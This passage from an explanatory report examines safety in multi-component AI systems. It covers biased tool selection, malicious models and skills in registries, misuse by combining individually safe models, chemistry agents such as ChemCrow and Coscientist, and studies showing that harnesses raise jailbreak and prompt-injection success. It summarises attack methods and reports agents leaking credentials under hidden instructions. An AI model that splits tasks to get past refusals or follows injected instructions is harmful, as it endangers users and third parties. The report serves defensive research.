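| States that the tool is actively maintained | 79.7% against 18.6% | 47.7% against 27.1% |
| Calls the tool the most effective and urges its use | 78.3% against 10.5% | 66.9% against 8.5% |
| Combines several such edits | 75.6% against 6.2% | 69.6% against 6.2% |

Each figure is the share of tests in which the model used that tool correctly. Stronger reasoning did not protect models against the edits. Of the ten models in the wider comparison, the reasoning model o4-mini was the most sensitive to the edit in the second row, using the edited tool correctly in 87% of cases and the original in none. Faghih and colleagues trace the problem to the protocols, which give the model no way to verify that a description matches what the tool does.

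Selection is also uneven when nobody is trying to influence it. Blankenstein and colleagues tested seven models on ten groups of five real tools, where every tool in a group could do the job. If a model picks tool i with probability Pᵢ from a group of K, its bias is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

This measure is the share of choices that would have to change to make the selection even. A model that picked one of five tools 60% of the time and each of the others 10% would score 0.4. The researchers computed the same measure for positions in the list and averaged the two. The seven models scored between 0.25 and 0.38.

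Training data can also shift preferences. When the researchers trained a small model further on text full of references to one tool, that tool's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. So a controller might favour a tool partly because of what was on the internet when developers collected the controller's training data.

A description can affect whether the model uses a tool at all. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), the small model Phi-4 called a tool on 45%, 92% or 77% of graph problems, depending on which of three descriptions it was given. If the tool were a safety check, a badly worded description could lead the controller to skip it.

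Blankenstein and colleagues propose a simple remedy for the bias. A second language model removes the tools that can't do the job, and the software picks at random from the rest. In their tests, the filter almost never let through an unsuitable tool and kept 89% of the suitable ones. This divides work fairly among honest providers, but it is less useful against a malicious tool that also does its advertised job, because the filter checks only whether a tool can do the job.

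### Unsafe models and tools in public libraries

HuggingGPT's shortlist used downloads as a rough guide to quality, but popularity isn't good evidence of safety. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained a model in pickle, a file format that can run code when someone loads the model. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 came only in that format. Nearly all such files are presumably harmless, but the scanners the researchers tested missed some known malicious ones.

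Estimates of how many models are dangerous depend heavily on what counts as dangerous. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, out of 1.41 million repositories. The company sells security products, and its count includes much that isn't malware. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of 3.27 million repositories that found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. A download doesn't always lead to an infection, so "victims" is probably too strong. The main campaign hid its malware in GGUF files, a different format from pickle, so avoiding pickle files doesn't remove the risk.

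*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), *MalSkills* (2026) and the study by Etteib and colleagues (2026) each report a large scan of skills.

| Study | Skills scanned | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |
| Etteib and colleagues | About 134,000 | 131 | 0.10% |

These shares are minimums, because each study could confirm only the cases its own methods had flagged. Of the 131 malicious skills in the last row, 82 were disguised as something harmless, and existing scanners missed most of those. *MalSkills* also found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three registries that advertise security checks.

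The averages hide a lot of variation between registries. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a report by Cisco, the network equipment company, that one campaign had planted more than 800 malicious skills in a single registry, about 20% of its contents. A single actor also accounted for 54% of the malicious activity in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. The platforms removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them, so disclosure does work, at least for skills that someone has found. (Installing an extension is also only one of the points at which an attacker can reach a harness.)

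Tool servers have more ordinary weaknesses. In July 2026, Padilla tested 414 public servers and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. About 92% of the servers didn't use OAuth, a standard way to control who may connect, although some may be open on purpose. Of the servers Padilla confirmed in one scan, 41.6% were gone three days later, so a developer who approves a list of tools may have to review it often.

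The share of malicious tools in a library can differ greatly from the share of calls that go to them. Suppose that five tools do the same job and one is malicious. A controller that chose at random would call it 20% of the time. If the malicious tool's description led the controller to call it seven times as often as each of the others, roughly the ratio in the two-tool tests, it would get 7 of every 11 calls, or 64%. The extra 44 points come from the interaction between the malicious tool and the controller's sensitivity to descriptions. Random selection would remove those points, but removing the original 20% requires taking the tool off the list.

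### Safe models that do harm together

None of the components has to be malicious, or even unsafe on its own. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired strong models that refuse harmful requests with weaker ones that usually comply but often lack the skill. In one test, the goal was to produce working programs with a deliberate security flaw, and there were 300 cases. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model, never succeeded alone because it nearly always refused. The weaker models did better with its help:

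| Weaker model | Success rate alone | Success rate with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

With Llama 2, the interaction effect is 42.7 − 3.3 − 0, or 39.4 percentage points. The combination joined Claude's ability with Llama 2's compliance, and neither model succeeded often alone. The description "individually safe" fits both models well, but not Mistral 7B or Mixtral, which each succeeded about a quarter of the time on their own. Mixtral gained only six percentage points from the combination.

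A language model wrote the test cases and another judged the results, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The jump from 3% to 43% is too large for that uncertainty to explain. However, all of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the balance between ability and willingness has changed since then.

Models that don't refuse harmful requests are now easy to find. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Such models are also becoming more capable. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, said in November 2026 that openly available models were almost as good as the best closed ones. Jones and colleagues expected combinations to become more dangerous as both kinds of model improved. That is likely for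 tasks that open models still can't do. For other tasks, a single open model may be able to do the work without refusing, in which case combining it with another model would add little, as with Mixtral.

### Testing models one at a time

Claude and Llama would both have passed a safety test that checked whether each model could produce the flawed programs alone, Claude because it refused and Llama because it wasn't capable enough. A pass rate doesn't distinguish these reasons, but the difference matters a great deal when someone combines the models. Testers could make single-model results more informative by recording refusals and failed attempts separately, as Jones and colleagues did.

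Testing every combination isn't possible, since the 3.27 million repositories in Düzgün's scan alone would make over five trillion pairs. It is more practical to test a new model with the most capable models that refuse almost nothing, and to repeat the test when a more capable one appears. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing for as long as a model is in use, because any later release by another company could create a dangerous pair.

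Interpreting the result of such a test would still take judgement. A model that explains computer logs well might help an attacker's weaker model, but it would also help the network's defenders. Jones and colleagues accept this and argue for weighing the benefits of an ability against its risks. A rule that no model may contribute to any harmful combination would exclude most useful models.

### What a controller can prevent

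In HuggingGPT, as in the travel-expenses example, only the controller received the whole request. It was therefore the only model that could recognise a harmful project made up of harmless-looking parts, and a well-trained controller should refuse many such projects. Its refusals matter more when the other components, like most chemistry software, never refuse anything.

Jones and colleagues studied a different situation, in which the attacker was effectively the controller and decided which model received each part of the task. The strong model, Claude, received only parts that were harmless in themselves, so more refusal training for it would have made little difference.

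Even a controller with good judgement may not know everything a user is trying to do, because users can reveal only part of what they want or spread a project over several conversations. A company that runs a model can probably catch some of these cases by looking for suspicious patterns in a customer's requests over time, but it can't see what the customer sends to other companies' models or runs on a private computer. The simplest way for someone determined to misuse a combination of models to avoid a careful controller is to call the models directly.

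## Language models that operate chemistry software and laboratory robots

HuggingGPT's controller chose models from a public hub that anyone could add to. Developers of chemistry assistants usually pick the tools themselves, so an attacker is less likely to be able to plant a malicious one. But the tools can be dangerous even when they work as intended, because some of them design molecules, others plan how to make them, and a few operate laboratory equipment.

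ChemCrow and Coscientist, both from 2023, are the best-documented early examples. GPT-4 controlled both systems, but it supplied much more of the chemistry in one than in the other.

### Making an insect repellent with ChemCrow

*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes ChemCrow, which connects GPT-4 to 18 tools. These include web and literature search, databases of molecules and prices, three safety tools, and software that predicts reactions and plans syntheses.

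GPT-4 writes a short piece of reasoning before each tool call, and the harness adds the tool's result to the text as an "observation". This repeats until GPT-4 writes a final answer.

When a user asked for the synthesis of an insect repellent, ChemCrow made DEET, a common one, in roughly these steps:

1. GPT-4 called a search tool to find a suitable compound. Another tool converted the compound's name into SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of text.
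2. The harness automatically checked the compound against lists of chemical weapons and their precursors, and against a database that records which substances are explosive.
3. GPT-4 called a planning tool, which uses an IBM model built for chemical reactions. The tool returned a route and translated it into actions for a machine.
4. IBM's robotic laboratory, RoboRXN, validated the procedure before running it. When it reported a fault, such as too little solvent, a language model revised the procedure and submitted it again.
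5. The execution tool asked the user for permission, and the robot carried out the synthesis.

ChemCrow also made three known catalysts this way, and all four syntheses gave the intended compounds. GPT-4 selected each step, but the specialist software supplied most of the chemistry. Bran and colleagues note that someone with access to the same tools could probably have got the same results by using them one at a time.

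### Running two reactions with Coscientist

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, a system controlled by GPT-4. This controller, called the Planner, has four commands, which search the web, look up technical documentation, run Python code and start an experiment. A second language model reads the web pages and sends its findings to the Planner. The components that run the code and operate the equipment contain no language model.

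In the main demonstration, Coscientist had to carry out two standard reactions that join carbon atoms, using a robot that measures and moves liquids. The Planner looked up both reactions online, picked suitable starting materials from those on the plate, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the robot. The robot's heating module had been released after GPT-4's training data ended, and the program used the wrong name for one of the module's commands. The Planner read the module's documentation and corrected the program, which then ran. Chemical analysis found the target products of both reactions. A person moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions.

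Coscientist had no specialist reaction model for this task. It relied on chemistry knowledge from GPT-4's training data and from web pages, and it used Wikipedia in about half of its runs.

| | ChemCrow | Coscientist |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of chemical knowledge | Reaction software and databases | GPT-4 and web pages |
| What decides the next step | GPT-4 | GPT-4, as the Planner |
| What acts on the world | IBM's robotic laboratory | A liquid-handling robot or a commercial cloud laboratory |
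| What catches mistakes | Safety lists and the laboratory's validation of procedures | Error messages and technical documentation |

A better language model would therefore probably improve the chemistry in Coscientist more than in ChemCrow. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2025) warn in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, a review since updated to September 2026, that researchers often credit the language model with results that the whole system produced. They recommend removing components one at a time to find out where a gain comes from, but neither 2023 system was fully tested this way.

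### Expert chemists and a language-model judge

Bran and colleagues gave 14 tasks to ChemCrow and to GPT-4 without tools. Four expert chemists graded the answers on chemical accuracy, quality of reasoning and completeness, and preferred ChemCrow overall, especially on harder tasks. GPT-4 alone did better on a few easy tasks, such as explaining how to make DEET or paracetamol, probably because it had memorised the answers. The two systems scored about the same on quality of reasoning, which makes sense because GPT-4 did the reasoning in both.

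A separate copy of GPT-4, used as a judge, preferred the answers from GPT-4 alone to ChemCrow's. Those answers were more fluent and looked more complete, but the chemists found invented facts in them. In the preprint of the same paper, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) wrote that the judge couldn't distinguish clearly wrong answers from ChemCrow's. They concluded that a model can't grade answers to a question if it lacks the knowledge to answer it.

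That is likely, but the judge's instructions may also have contributed to the disagreement. The judge was told to grade only whether an answer addressed the task and whether the overall reasoning was correct, and wasn't asked to check individual facts. The comparison was also between 18 tools and none, so it doesn't show which tools helped.

Boiko and colleagues tested Coscientist's web search by asking for instructions to make seven compounds and scoring the answers from 1 to 5. GPT-4 with search scored 5 in every trial for four of the compounds, including aspirin and paracetamol. It was the only system to reach the pass mark of 3 for ibuprofen. But for two very common compounds, it scored below some of the models without search. Boiko and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring was partly subjective.

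### Software that is dangerous on its own

Some of the risk in these systems exists before anyone adds a language model. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed the scoring in MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules, to favour toxic ones. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program then proposed known chemical warfare agents. The experiment didn't involve a chatbot, and the researchers made none of the molecules.

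He, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Risks of AI in Chemical Science with Agents*, examined publicly available software for planning syntheses and predicting toxicity. The planning software gave routes with high reliability scores for more than 1,400 toxic substances, though these computed scores don't show that every route would work in a laboratory. The toxicity software was good at picking out toxic compounds from a larger set. Drug developers need this ability to avoid such compounds, but a malicious user could use the same ranking to find them.

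None of these programs has any information about the user's purpose, so they can't distinguish a safety study from an attempt to cause harm.

### What the language model and the laboratory add

Specialist software takes time to learn, but a language model can let people use it by writing ordinary sentences. Bran and colleagues count this among ChemCrow's benefits because it lowers the barrier for non-experts. They also argue that extensive safeguards are not currently essential because ChemCrow's risks are similar to those of its tools used separately.

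The argument is reasonable for a trained chemist who could use the tools anyway, but a novice might be able to use them only with the language model's help. How much the model adds to the risk of misuse therefore depends on the user's skill as well as on the other components. The ChemCrow evaluation doesn't show how much the model adds, because it measured the quality of answers and not what novices could do with them.

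Making a substance takes much more than a plan. Alampara and colleagues list three obstacles: specialised equipment, regulated starting materials, and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that chemists learn at the bench and rarely write down. They note that testers have found ways around some of these barriers, which are therefore no reason for complacency. A robotic laboratory provides the equipment and replaces some of the manual skill, but it can only use the materials it has.

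Laboratory robots don't need language models either. Kumar and colleagues describe a mobile robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days in 2020. A conventional algorithm chose the experiments. Remote access to robotic laboratories is likely to grow. In July 2026, the US National Science Foundation announced funding for 20 teams to set up a national network of laboratories that researchers can program remotely.

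A laboratory can also check the experiments it receives, so more access does not necessarily mean more risk. Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes argue in *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (2023), an early paper on Coscientist, that commercial cloud laboratories, which screen and monitor experiments, are safer than equipment that someone simply connects to the internet.

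ChemCrow prompts the user for approval before it starts a robot. This can prevent accidents but does little against misuse, because the person who approves the experiment is the one who requested it. Kumar and colleagues recommend keeping permission entirely separate from the language model. Their suggestions include identity checks, limits on which chemicals the system can use, a list of allowed actions and an independent emergency stop.

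### Corrections and refusals

Adding tools can also reduce risk, for example when a database lookup replaces a fact that the language model would otherwise have invented. In one test cited by Kumar and colleagues, extra information and better prompts cut a language model's typical error in estimating a molecular property by about four-fifths, with no change to the model.

But tools also allow new mistakes. Kumar and colleagues point out that a system can choose the wrong tool, misread a correct result, or combine valid steps in an order that doesn't work. Errors can also occur after the language model has finished. Coscientist wrote a valid program to analyse a caffeine sample at a cloud laboratory. The program ran, but the equipment injected an air bubble along with the sample, which checking the code would not have caught.

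The base model still strongly affects the risk of some accidents. AutoLabs, a 2026 system, turns a chemist's request into instructions for a liquid-handling robot. Kumar and colleagues report that stronger reasoning models cut its errors in quantities by more than 85%.

ChemCrow's safety tools mainly address misuse. If a requested compound is on a list of chemical weapons or precursors, the harness stops the task, regardless of what GPT-4 would have done. The 2023 version checked only for listed compounds, while the 2024 version also warns when a molecule resembles one. These checks cover only known dangers and molecules similar to them. This is a bigger weakness than the one Alampara and colleagues criticise, which is that ChemCrow's refusals are reactive because the system checks only after a request arrives. Most checkers work the same way.

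Information from a tool can also lead the language model to refuse a request. Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes gave Coscientist 11 requests involving controlled drugs and chemical weapons, without carrying out any experiments. It produced plans for four and refused seven, five of them only after a web search returned information about the substance. The search results therefore seem to have helped the model identify dangerous requests, but those five refusals also depended on what the search found. Eleven requests are too few to estimate a refusal rate reliably, and the study did not compare Coscientist with GPT-4 without search.

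### Chemistry tools and laboratory safety

Laboratory accidents often result from hazards that nobody noticed. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models notice such hazards, using 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios. For each scenario, a model had to list the hazards or predict the consequences of an unsafe action. No model scored above 70% on identifying hazards.

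Zhou and colleagues then added ChemCrow's tools to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but found no significant improvement. Accuracy fell slightly on the text-only multiple-choice questions and rose slightly on the scenarios, mostly in predicting consequences. They suggest that the longer scenarios gave the search component more context, and that it often missed relevant information when the questions were short.

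To test retrieval separately, the researchers gave several models a standard system that looks up relevant documents. Most of the models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did worse with it. The researchers think accurate but general safety information distracted the models from the details of the question.

This seems to conflict with the ChemCrow evaluation, in which tools improved accuracy. The results may differ because the mistakes were of different kinds. ChemCrow's tools corrected facts about molecules and reactions. In LabSafety Bench, the most common cause of wrong answers was poor judgement about which hazards mattered most. In one case, GPT-4o wrote repeatedly about the risk of fire and left out burns and harmful vapours. Looking up more facts about the solvents wouldn't necessarily correct that.

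The models in this test are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. The finding about tools is more likely to hold for newer models, because a tool that supplies facts may not help with a problem of judgement. The test measured only knowledge of safety, so it doesn't show whether ChemCrow's tools make accidents more or less likely in a real laboratory.

### SciGuard as a mediator

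For software that can't assess a user's purpose, He and colleagues proposed SciGuard, which leaves the scientific software unchanged and places a language model between it and the user. The model interprets the request, looks up hazards and regulations, and considers earlier requests. It then decides whether to run the software and how much of the result to pass on.

SciGuard is a controller that also serves as a checker. To test it with three base models, He and colleagues used 432 harmful requests and 60 prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Another language model scored how harmless the answers were, with 5 as the best score, and people confirmed a sample of the scores.

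| Base model | Harmful requests, alone | Harmful requests, with SciGuard | Evasive prompts, alone | Evasive prompts, with SciGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.89 | 5.00 | 4.33 | 5.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.98 | 5.00 | 3.60 | 4.88 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.63 | 4.91 | 2.85 | 3.43 |

SciGuard improved every score but didn't make up for a weak base model. On the evasive prompts, Mixtral with SciGuard was still less safe than GPT-4 alone. This is unsurprising, since SciGuard relies on the base model to interpret the request and apply the rules.

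ChemCrow, tested with GPT-4, scored 4.92 on the harmful requests and 4.88 on the evasive prompts, so it was slightly safer than GPT-4 alone on the first test and clearly safer on the second. But when He and colleagues assembled the evasive prompts, they dropped those that GPT-4 had handled perfectly. This put GPT-4 alone at a disadvantage and may have exaggerated the gains of systems built on it.

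High averages can also hide serious failures. If 1 is the lowest possible score, an average of 4.89 over 432 requests could mean that about 12 answers were as harmful as possible and the rest were perfectly safe.

SciGuard achieved its scores without losing scientific knowledge. With GPT-4, it answered 90% of a set of science questions correctly, compared with 87.5% for GPT-4 alone and 80% for ChemCrow. He et al. acknowledge that its decisions still depend partly on what users say about themselves, which may be incomplete or false, and they recommend further work on detecting concealed intentions. SciGuard may also block safe substances or miss dangerous ones. Users can bypass it by running chemistry software directly, since much of that software is free to download.

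### The same models in five scientific harnesses

A larger and more recent experiment than ChemCrow's suggests that a chemistry harness does not usually make a model safer, although ChemCrow's results might suggest that it does. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested four OpenAI models alone and in five scientific harnesses: CACTUS, ChemToolAgent, Biomni, STELLA and DrugAgent. Every system received the same 50 harmful chemistry requests. Because each comparison used the same base model, the difference in harmful compliance measures the effect of the whole harness, including its tools.

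Each system first received every request three times, exactly as written. The researchers counted a request as successful if at least one of the three answers gave substantive harmful help. The results were:

| Base model | No harness | CACTUS | ChemToolAgent | Biomni | STELLA | DrugAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 4% | 20% | 24% | 2% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 8% | 8% | 14% | 4% | 50% |
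| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 14% | 10% | 8% | 8% | 28% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

One request accounts for two percentage points, so small differences mean little. The large differences remain when every answer is counted, rather than only the worst of three for each request. In DrugAgent, 50% of GPT-5.2's individual answers were harmful, compared with 1.3% without a harness.

GPT-6-Luna barely changed, but its low refusal rate makes this less reassuring. It explicitly refused only 46% of the time on its own and about 9% in DrugAgent. Most of its other answers gave no real help, according to the judges, but Lee and colleagues can't tell from the totals what those answers contained. If many were failed attempts to help, a more capable model might succeed.

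The researchers also used an adaptive attack, in which software revises each request on the basis of the model's earlier answers. The attack success rates were:

| Base model | No harness | CACTUS | ChemToolAgent | Biomni | STELLA | DrugAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 36% | 76% | 76% | 62% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 60% | 60% | 56% | 54% | 38% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 66% | 42% | 50% | 50% | 28% |
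| GPT-6-Luna | 2% | 24% | 26% | 28% | 30% | 8% |

The rate rose in 19 of the 20 combinations. STELLA had barely changed the rate for direct requests, but under attack it raised GPT-5.5's rate from 2% to 54%. A developer who tested it only with direct requests would have missed this increase. GPT-5.5 explicitly refused 80% of the requests under attack on its own, but 6% to 20% in the harnesses.

The exception was CACTUS with GPT-5.2, where the success rate fell from 56% to 36% and refusals rose from 10% to 40%. The fall in success could be partly chance, because it is only about twice the sampling error expected with 50 requests and was one of 20 comparisons. But there is other evidence that CACTUS sometimes helps. Lee and colleagues also tried two fixed rewordings of the requests, and one of them worked less well in CACTUS than against the bare model for all four models.

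### Upgrading the base model

The second table also shows that testing the base model alone can be misleading. Without a harness, replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5 cuts the attack success rate by 54 percentage points. The same replacement cuts it by only 8 to 20 points in four of the harnesses and raises it by 24 points in CACTUS.

The upgrade from GPT-5.6-Luna to GPT-6-Luna shows the opposite pattern, with the rate falling by 8 points without a harness but by 16 to 42 points in the five harnesses. Comparing only the bare models would have understated the benefit of this upgrade and overstated the benefit of the other.

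These are interaction effects, which a single average such as a Shapley value would hide. The marginal contribution of CACTUS is −20 points with GPT-5.2 and +58 points with GPT-5.5, so a developer choosing between those two models needs both figures.

### How dangerous the answers were

A high rate of harmful compliance doesn't mean that the answers would have worked, because chemists didn't verify the chemistry. All three judges were GPT-5.5 with different instructions, so they could share the same errors. In the ChemCrow evaluation, a GPT-4 judge preferred fluent answers with invented facts. GPT-5.5 is a far better model, but the same kind of mistake could still inflate these figures.

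DrugAgent had the highest rates of answers judged harmful on direct requests, but it made the models worse at science. GPT-5.2's accuracy on 50 difficult science questions fell from 62% to 28% in DrugAgent, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Some of the answers that the judges counted as harmful may therefore have been useless, though they would still show that the model had become more willing to help.

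Scientific ability and harmful compliance were generally only loosely linked. ChemToolAgent raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 68% and its harmful compliance on direct requests to 20%. STELLA raised accuracy further, to 76%, but left harmful compliance at 2%. So a harness can make a model better at science without making it comply more often with direct harmful requests, although STELLA offered no such protection against the adaptive attack.

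The adaptive attack ran only once on each system because of its cost. Another run might change individual figures by several points, but a rise from one successful request to 30, as with GPT-5.5 in CACTUS, is much too large for that variation to explain.

ChemCrow's better results in the SciGuard tests don't contradict these findings, because ChemCrow wasn't among the five harnesses and the requests, base models and scoring were all different. ChemCrow's automatic safety checks may also have helped, but nobody has tested the system with and without them on the same requests.

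### Which part of the harness is responsible

In exploratory runs, Lee and colleagues switched off parts of two harnesses, STELLA and Biomni. Removing the external tools changed the success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points in either direction, although the chemistry tools seem the most obvious source of risk because they give the model information and abilities it didn't have. Under the adaptive attack with GPT-5.5, STELLA's success rate was 54% when complete, 52% without tools and 56% without its memory. Biomni's was 56% when complete and 60% without tools. With GPT-6-Luna, removing the tools lowered the rate from 30% to 28% in STELLA and from 28% to 22% in Biomni.

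In these two harnesses, most of the increase remained after the tools were removed, although STELLA kept its code interpreter, which it needs to produce a final answer. The tools alone are therefore unlikely to explain the effect, but the cause remains unidentified. The standing instructions, the added context, the repeated calls to the model and the way the harness passes text between steps could each contribute. The complete and reduced versions differed by at most three requests, so the runs can't show whether the tools have a small effect.

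Lee and colleagues warn that removing one part of a harness often disrupts the others, and they don't claim to have isolated any component. A more informative experiment would start with GPT-5.5 in a minimal harness and add STELLA's instructions, repeated calls and tools, separately and in combination. It would run the attack several times on each version.

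## Changing the model or the harness while holding the other fixed

The five chemistry harnesses made some models much less safe and barely affected others. In 2026, researchers ran the same kind of experiment on agents that do office work, serve bank customers and write software. They paired several models with several harnesses and gave every pairing the same tasks. A grid like this can separate the effects of the model, the harness and the interaction between them.

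### Why both have to vary

Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, measured how often instructions hidden in a file or message led an agent to do something harmful. Suppose a company used the model GLM-5.2 in a harness called OpenClaw, then moved to the model MiniMax M3 in a harness called Nanobot. By their measurements, its attack success rate would fall from 54.7% to 26.8%. Those two figures don't show which change helped, but the other two pairings do:

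| | OpenClaw | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% |

Changing only the harness would have lowered the rate by 42.1 percentage points, to 12.6%. Changing the model as well raised it from there by 14.2 points. In OpenClaw, however, the same model change lowers the rate by 23.5 points, so which model is safer depends on the harness.

With no interaction, the two separate reductions would add up and give a rate of 54.7 − 42.1 − 23.5, or −10.9%, which is impossible. The interaction effect, in percentage points, is therefore:

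$$26.8 - (-10.9) = 37.7$$

In a larger grid, the rate for model m in harness h is the sum of four terms:

$$r_{mh} = \bar{r} + a_m + b_h + c_{mh}$$

Here r̄ is the average over the whole grid. The term aₘ is how far model m's average over all harnesses lies above or below r̄, and bₕ is the same for harness h, averaged over all models. The interaction, cₘₕ, is whatever remains. A safety test that runs many models in a single harness can't separate aₘ from cₘₕ, so its ranking of the models may hold only for that harness.

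### Twelve pairings in HarnessRisk

Bai and colleagues wrote 128 cases with simulated accounts and services, each combining an ordinary task with a hidden instruction that serves an attacker. In one case, the user asks the agent to set up a search index and summarise three policy topics. The task's configuration file specifies an access token in plain text and sharing with the whole workspace. A safe agent writes the summary without adopting either setting.

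The researchers ran each case three times on 14 pairings, and attack success ranged from 12.6% to 80.9%. Four models ran in all three harnesses:

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% | 67.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% | 52.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% | 30.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% | 24.3% |
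| Average | 55.2% | 33.0% | 42.4% | 43.5% |

GLM-5.2 had the widest spread across harnesses, at 42.1 points, and the four models in OpenClaw had a spread of 49.7 points. Averages are a fairer comparison than extremes, especially as there are more models than harnesses. Swapping the model within the same harness changed the rate by 26.8 points on average, compared with 18.7 points for swapping the harness with the same model. By the formula, the models account for 66.0% of the variation among the 12 rates, the harnesses for 18.5% and the interaction for 15.5%.

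The interaction was still large enough to change the ranking. MiniMax M3 was the safest model in OpenClaw and Hermes, but GLM-5.2 was the safest in Nanobot. The gap between these two models was at least 9 points in every harness, well above the variation between repeated runs. Kimi K2.6 had the highest rate in all three harnesses, though it practically tied with DeepSeek V4 Pro in Hermes.

It is unclear why GLM-5.2 changed so much. In one case, it released new credentials to the attacker in OpenClaw but rejected the same request in Nanobot. Bai and colleagues suggest that the harnesses differ in how they present the source of a text and what the user has authorised, but acknowledge that individual cases don't prove it. OpenClaw also ran at its lowest reasoning setting, while other settings stayed at their defaults. Some of OpenClaw's high rates may therefore be due to models reasoning less.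 If so, the experiment didn't hold the model entirely fixed.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate may be lower in Nanobot partly because it completed fewer of the users' tasks there (80.0%, compared with 94.5% in OpenClaw). This explains little for GLM-5.2, which completed more than 92% in both harnesses.

Nor did GLM-5.2 simply overlook the attacks in OpenClaw. It explicitly identified a danger in 92.2% of runs, yet the attack succeeded in 54.7%. Those percentages add up to 146.9%, so in at least 46.9% of runs the model identified a danger and the attack succeeded anyway. (A language model judged the runs, and its verdicts on attack success matched automatic checks about 90% of the time.)

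### A larger study with small average effects

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a preregistered study, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It scored 60,112 answers from six models to questions about social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and when to refuse a request. Each model answered in a plain call and in three harnesses. In ReAct, the model can reason and call tools before it answers. In the second, another call to the same model criticises the answer, and the model may revise it. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each part in a separate call, and combines the results in a final call.

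| Set-up | Safe answers | Change from plain call, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain call | 75.9% | – |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

Much of the loss in map-reduce came from a fault in how the harness passed on the questions. Three of the four sets were multiple-choice, but the model usually left out the answer options when it split a question. In a sample of 150 questions, half contained options, but at most 4% of the inputs to any one of the separate calls did. The final call received the options but had to choose among them using answers that the separate calls had usually written without seeing them.

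Gringras then restored the options for 200 questions and five models. Of the 1,000 answers in each condition, 854 were safe in a plain call, 681 in the original map-reduce and 784 with the options restored. The repair recovered about 60% of the loss overall, 91% for Claude Opus 4.6 and none for Llama 4. It also added an instruction to consider the options, so the cause of the remaining loss is unclear.

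Large effects on individual models can also cancel out in the averages. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points, but the average change across the models was only 0.4 points.

The critic's small average effect likewise combines gains and losses. The critic raised scores by 4.1 points on misconceptions and 2.1 on sycophancy. But on bias questions where the passage contained the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%.

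Gringras examined such losses by changing only the review instructions and keeping the number of calls the same. The strongest instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy on the bias questions for all six models, by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22.0 points for Mistral Large 2. Models tended to answer that the question couldn't be determined, even when the passage gave the answer. A few sentences in a harness can therefore have a larger effect than an additional call to the model.

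The form of the test also affected the scores. When Gringras asked five models the same sycophancy questions without answer options, the share of safe answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3%. The scoring method changed too, from matching the chosen option to using a language-model judge, so the models' behavior may have changed less than the scores did. Studies that compare models or harnesses have to keep the question format and scoring method the same.

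### Why the two results are compatible

Gringras reports that the choice of harness explains only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes. These outcomes are individual answers, each scored as safe or unsafe. Most of the variation among them comes from the questions and from chance, so even a large harness effect accounts for only a small share.

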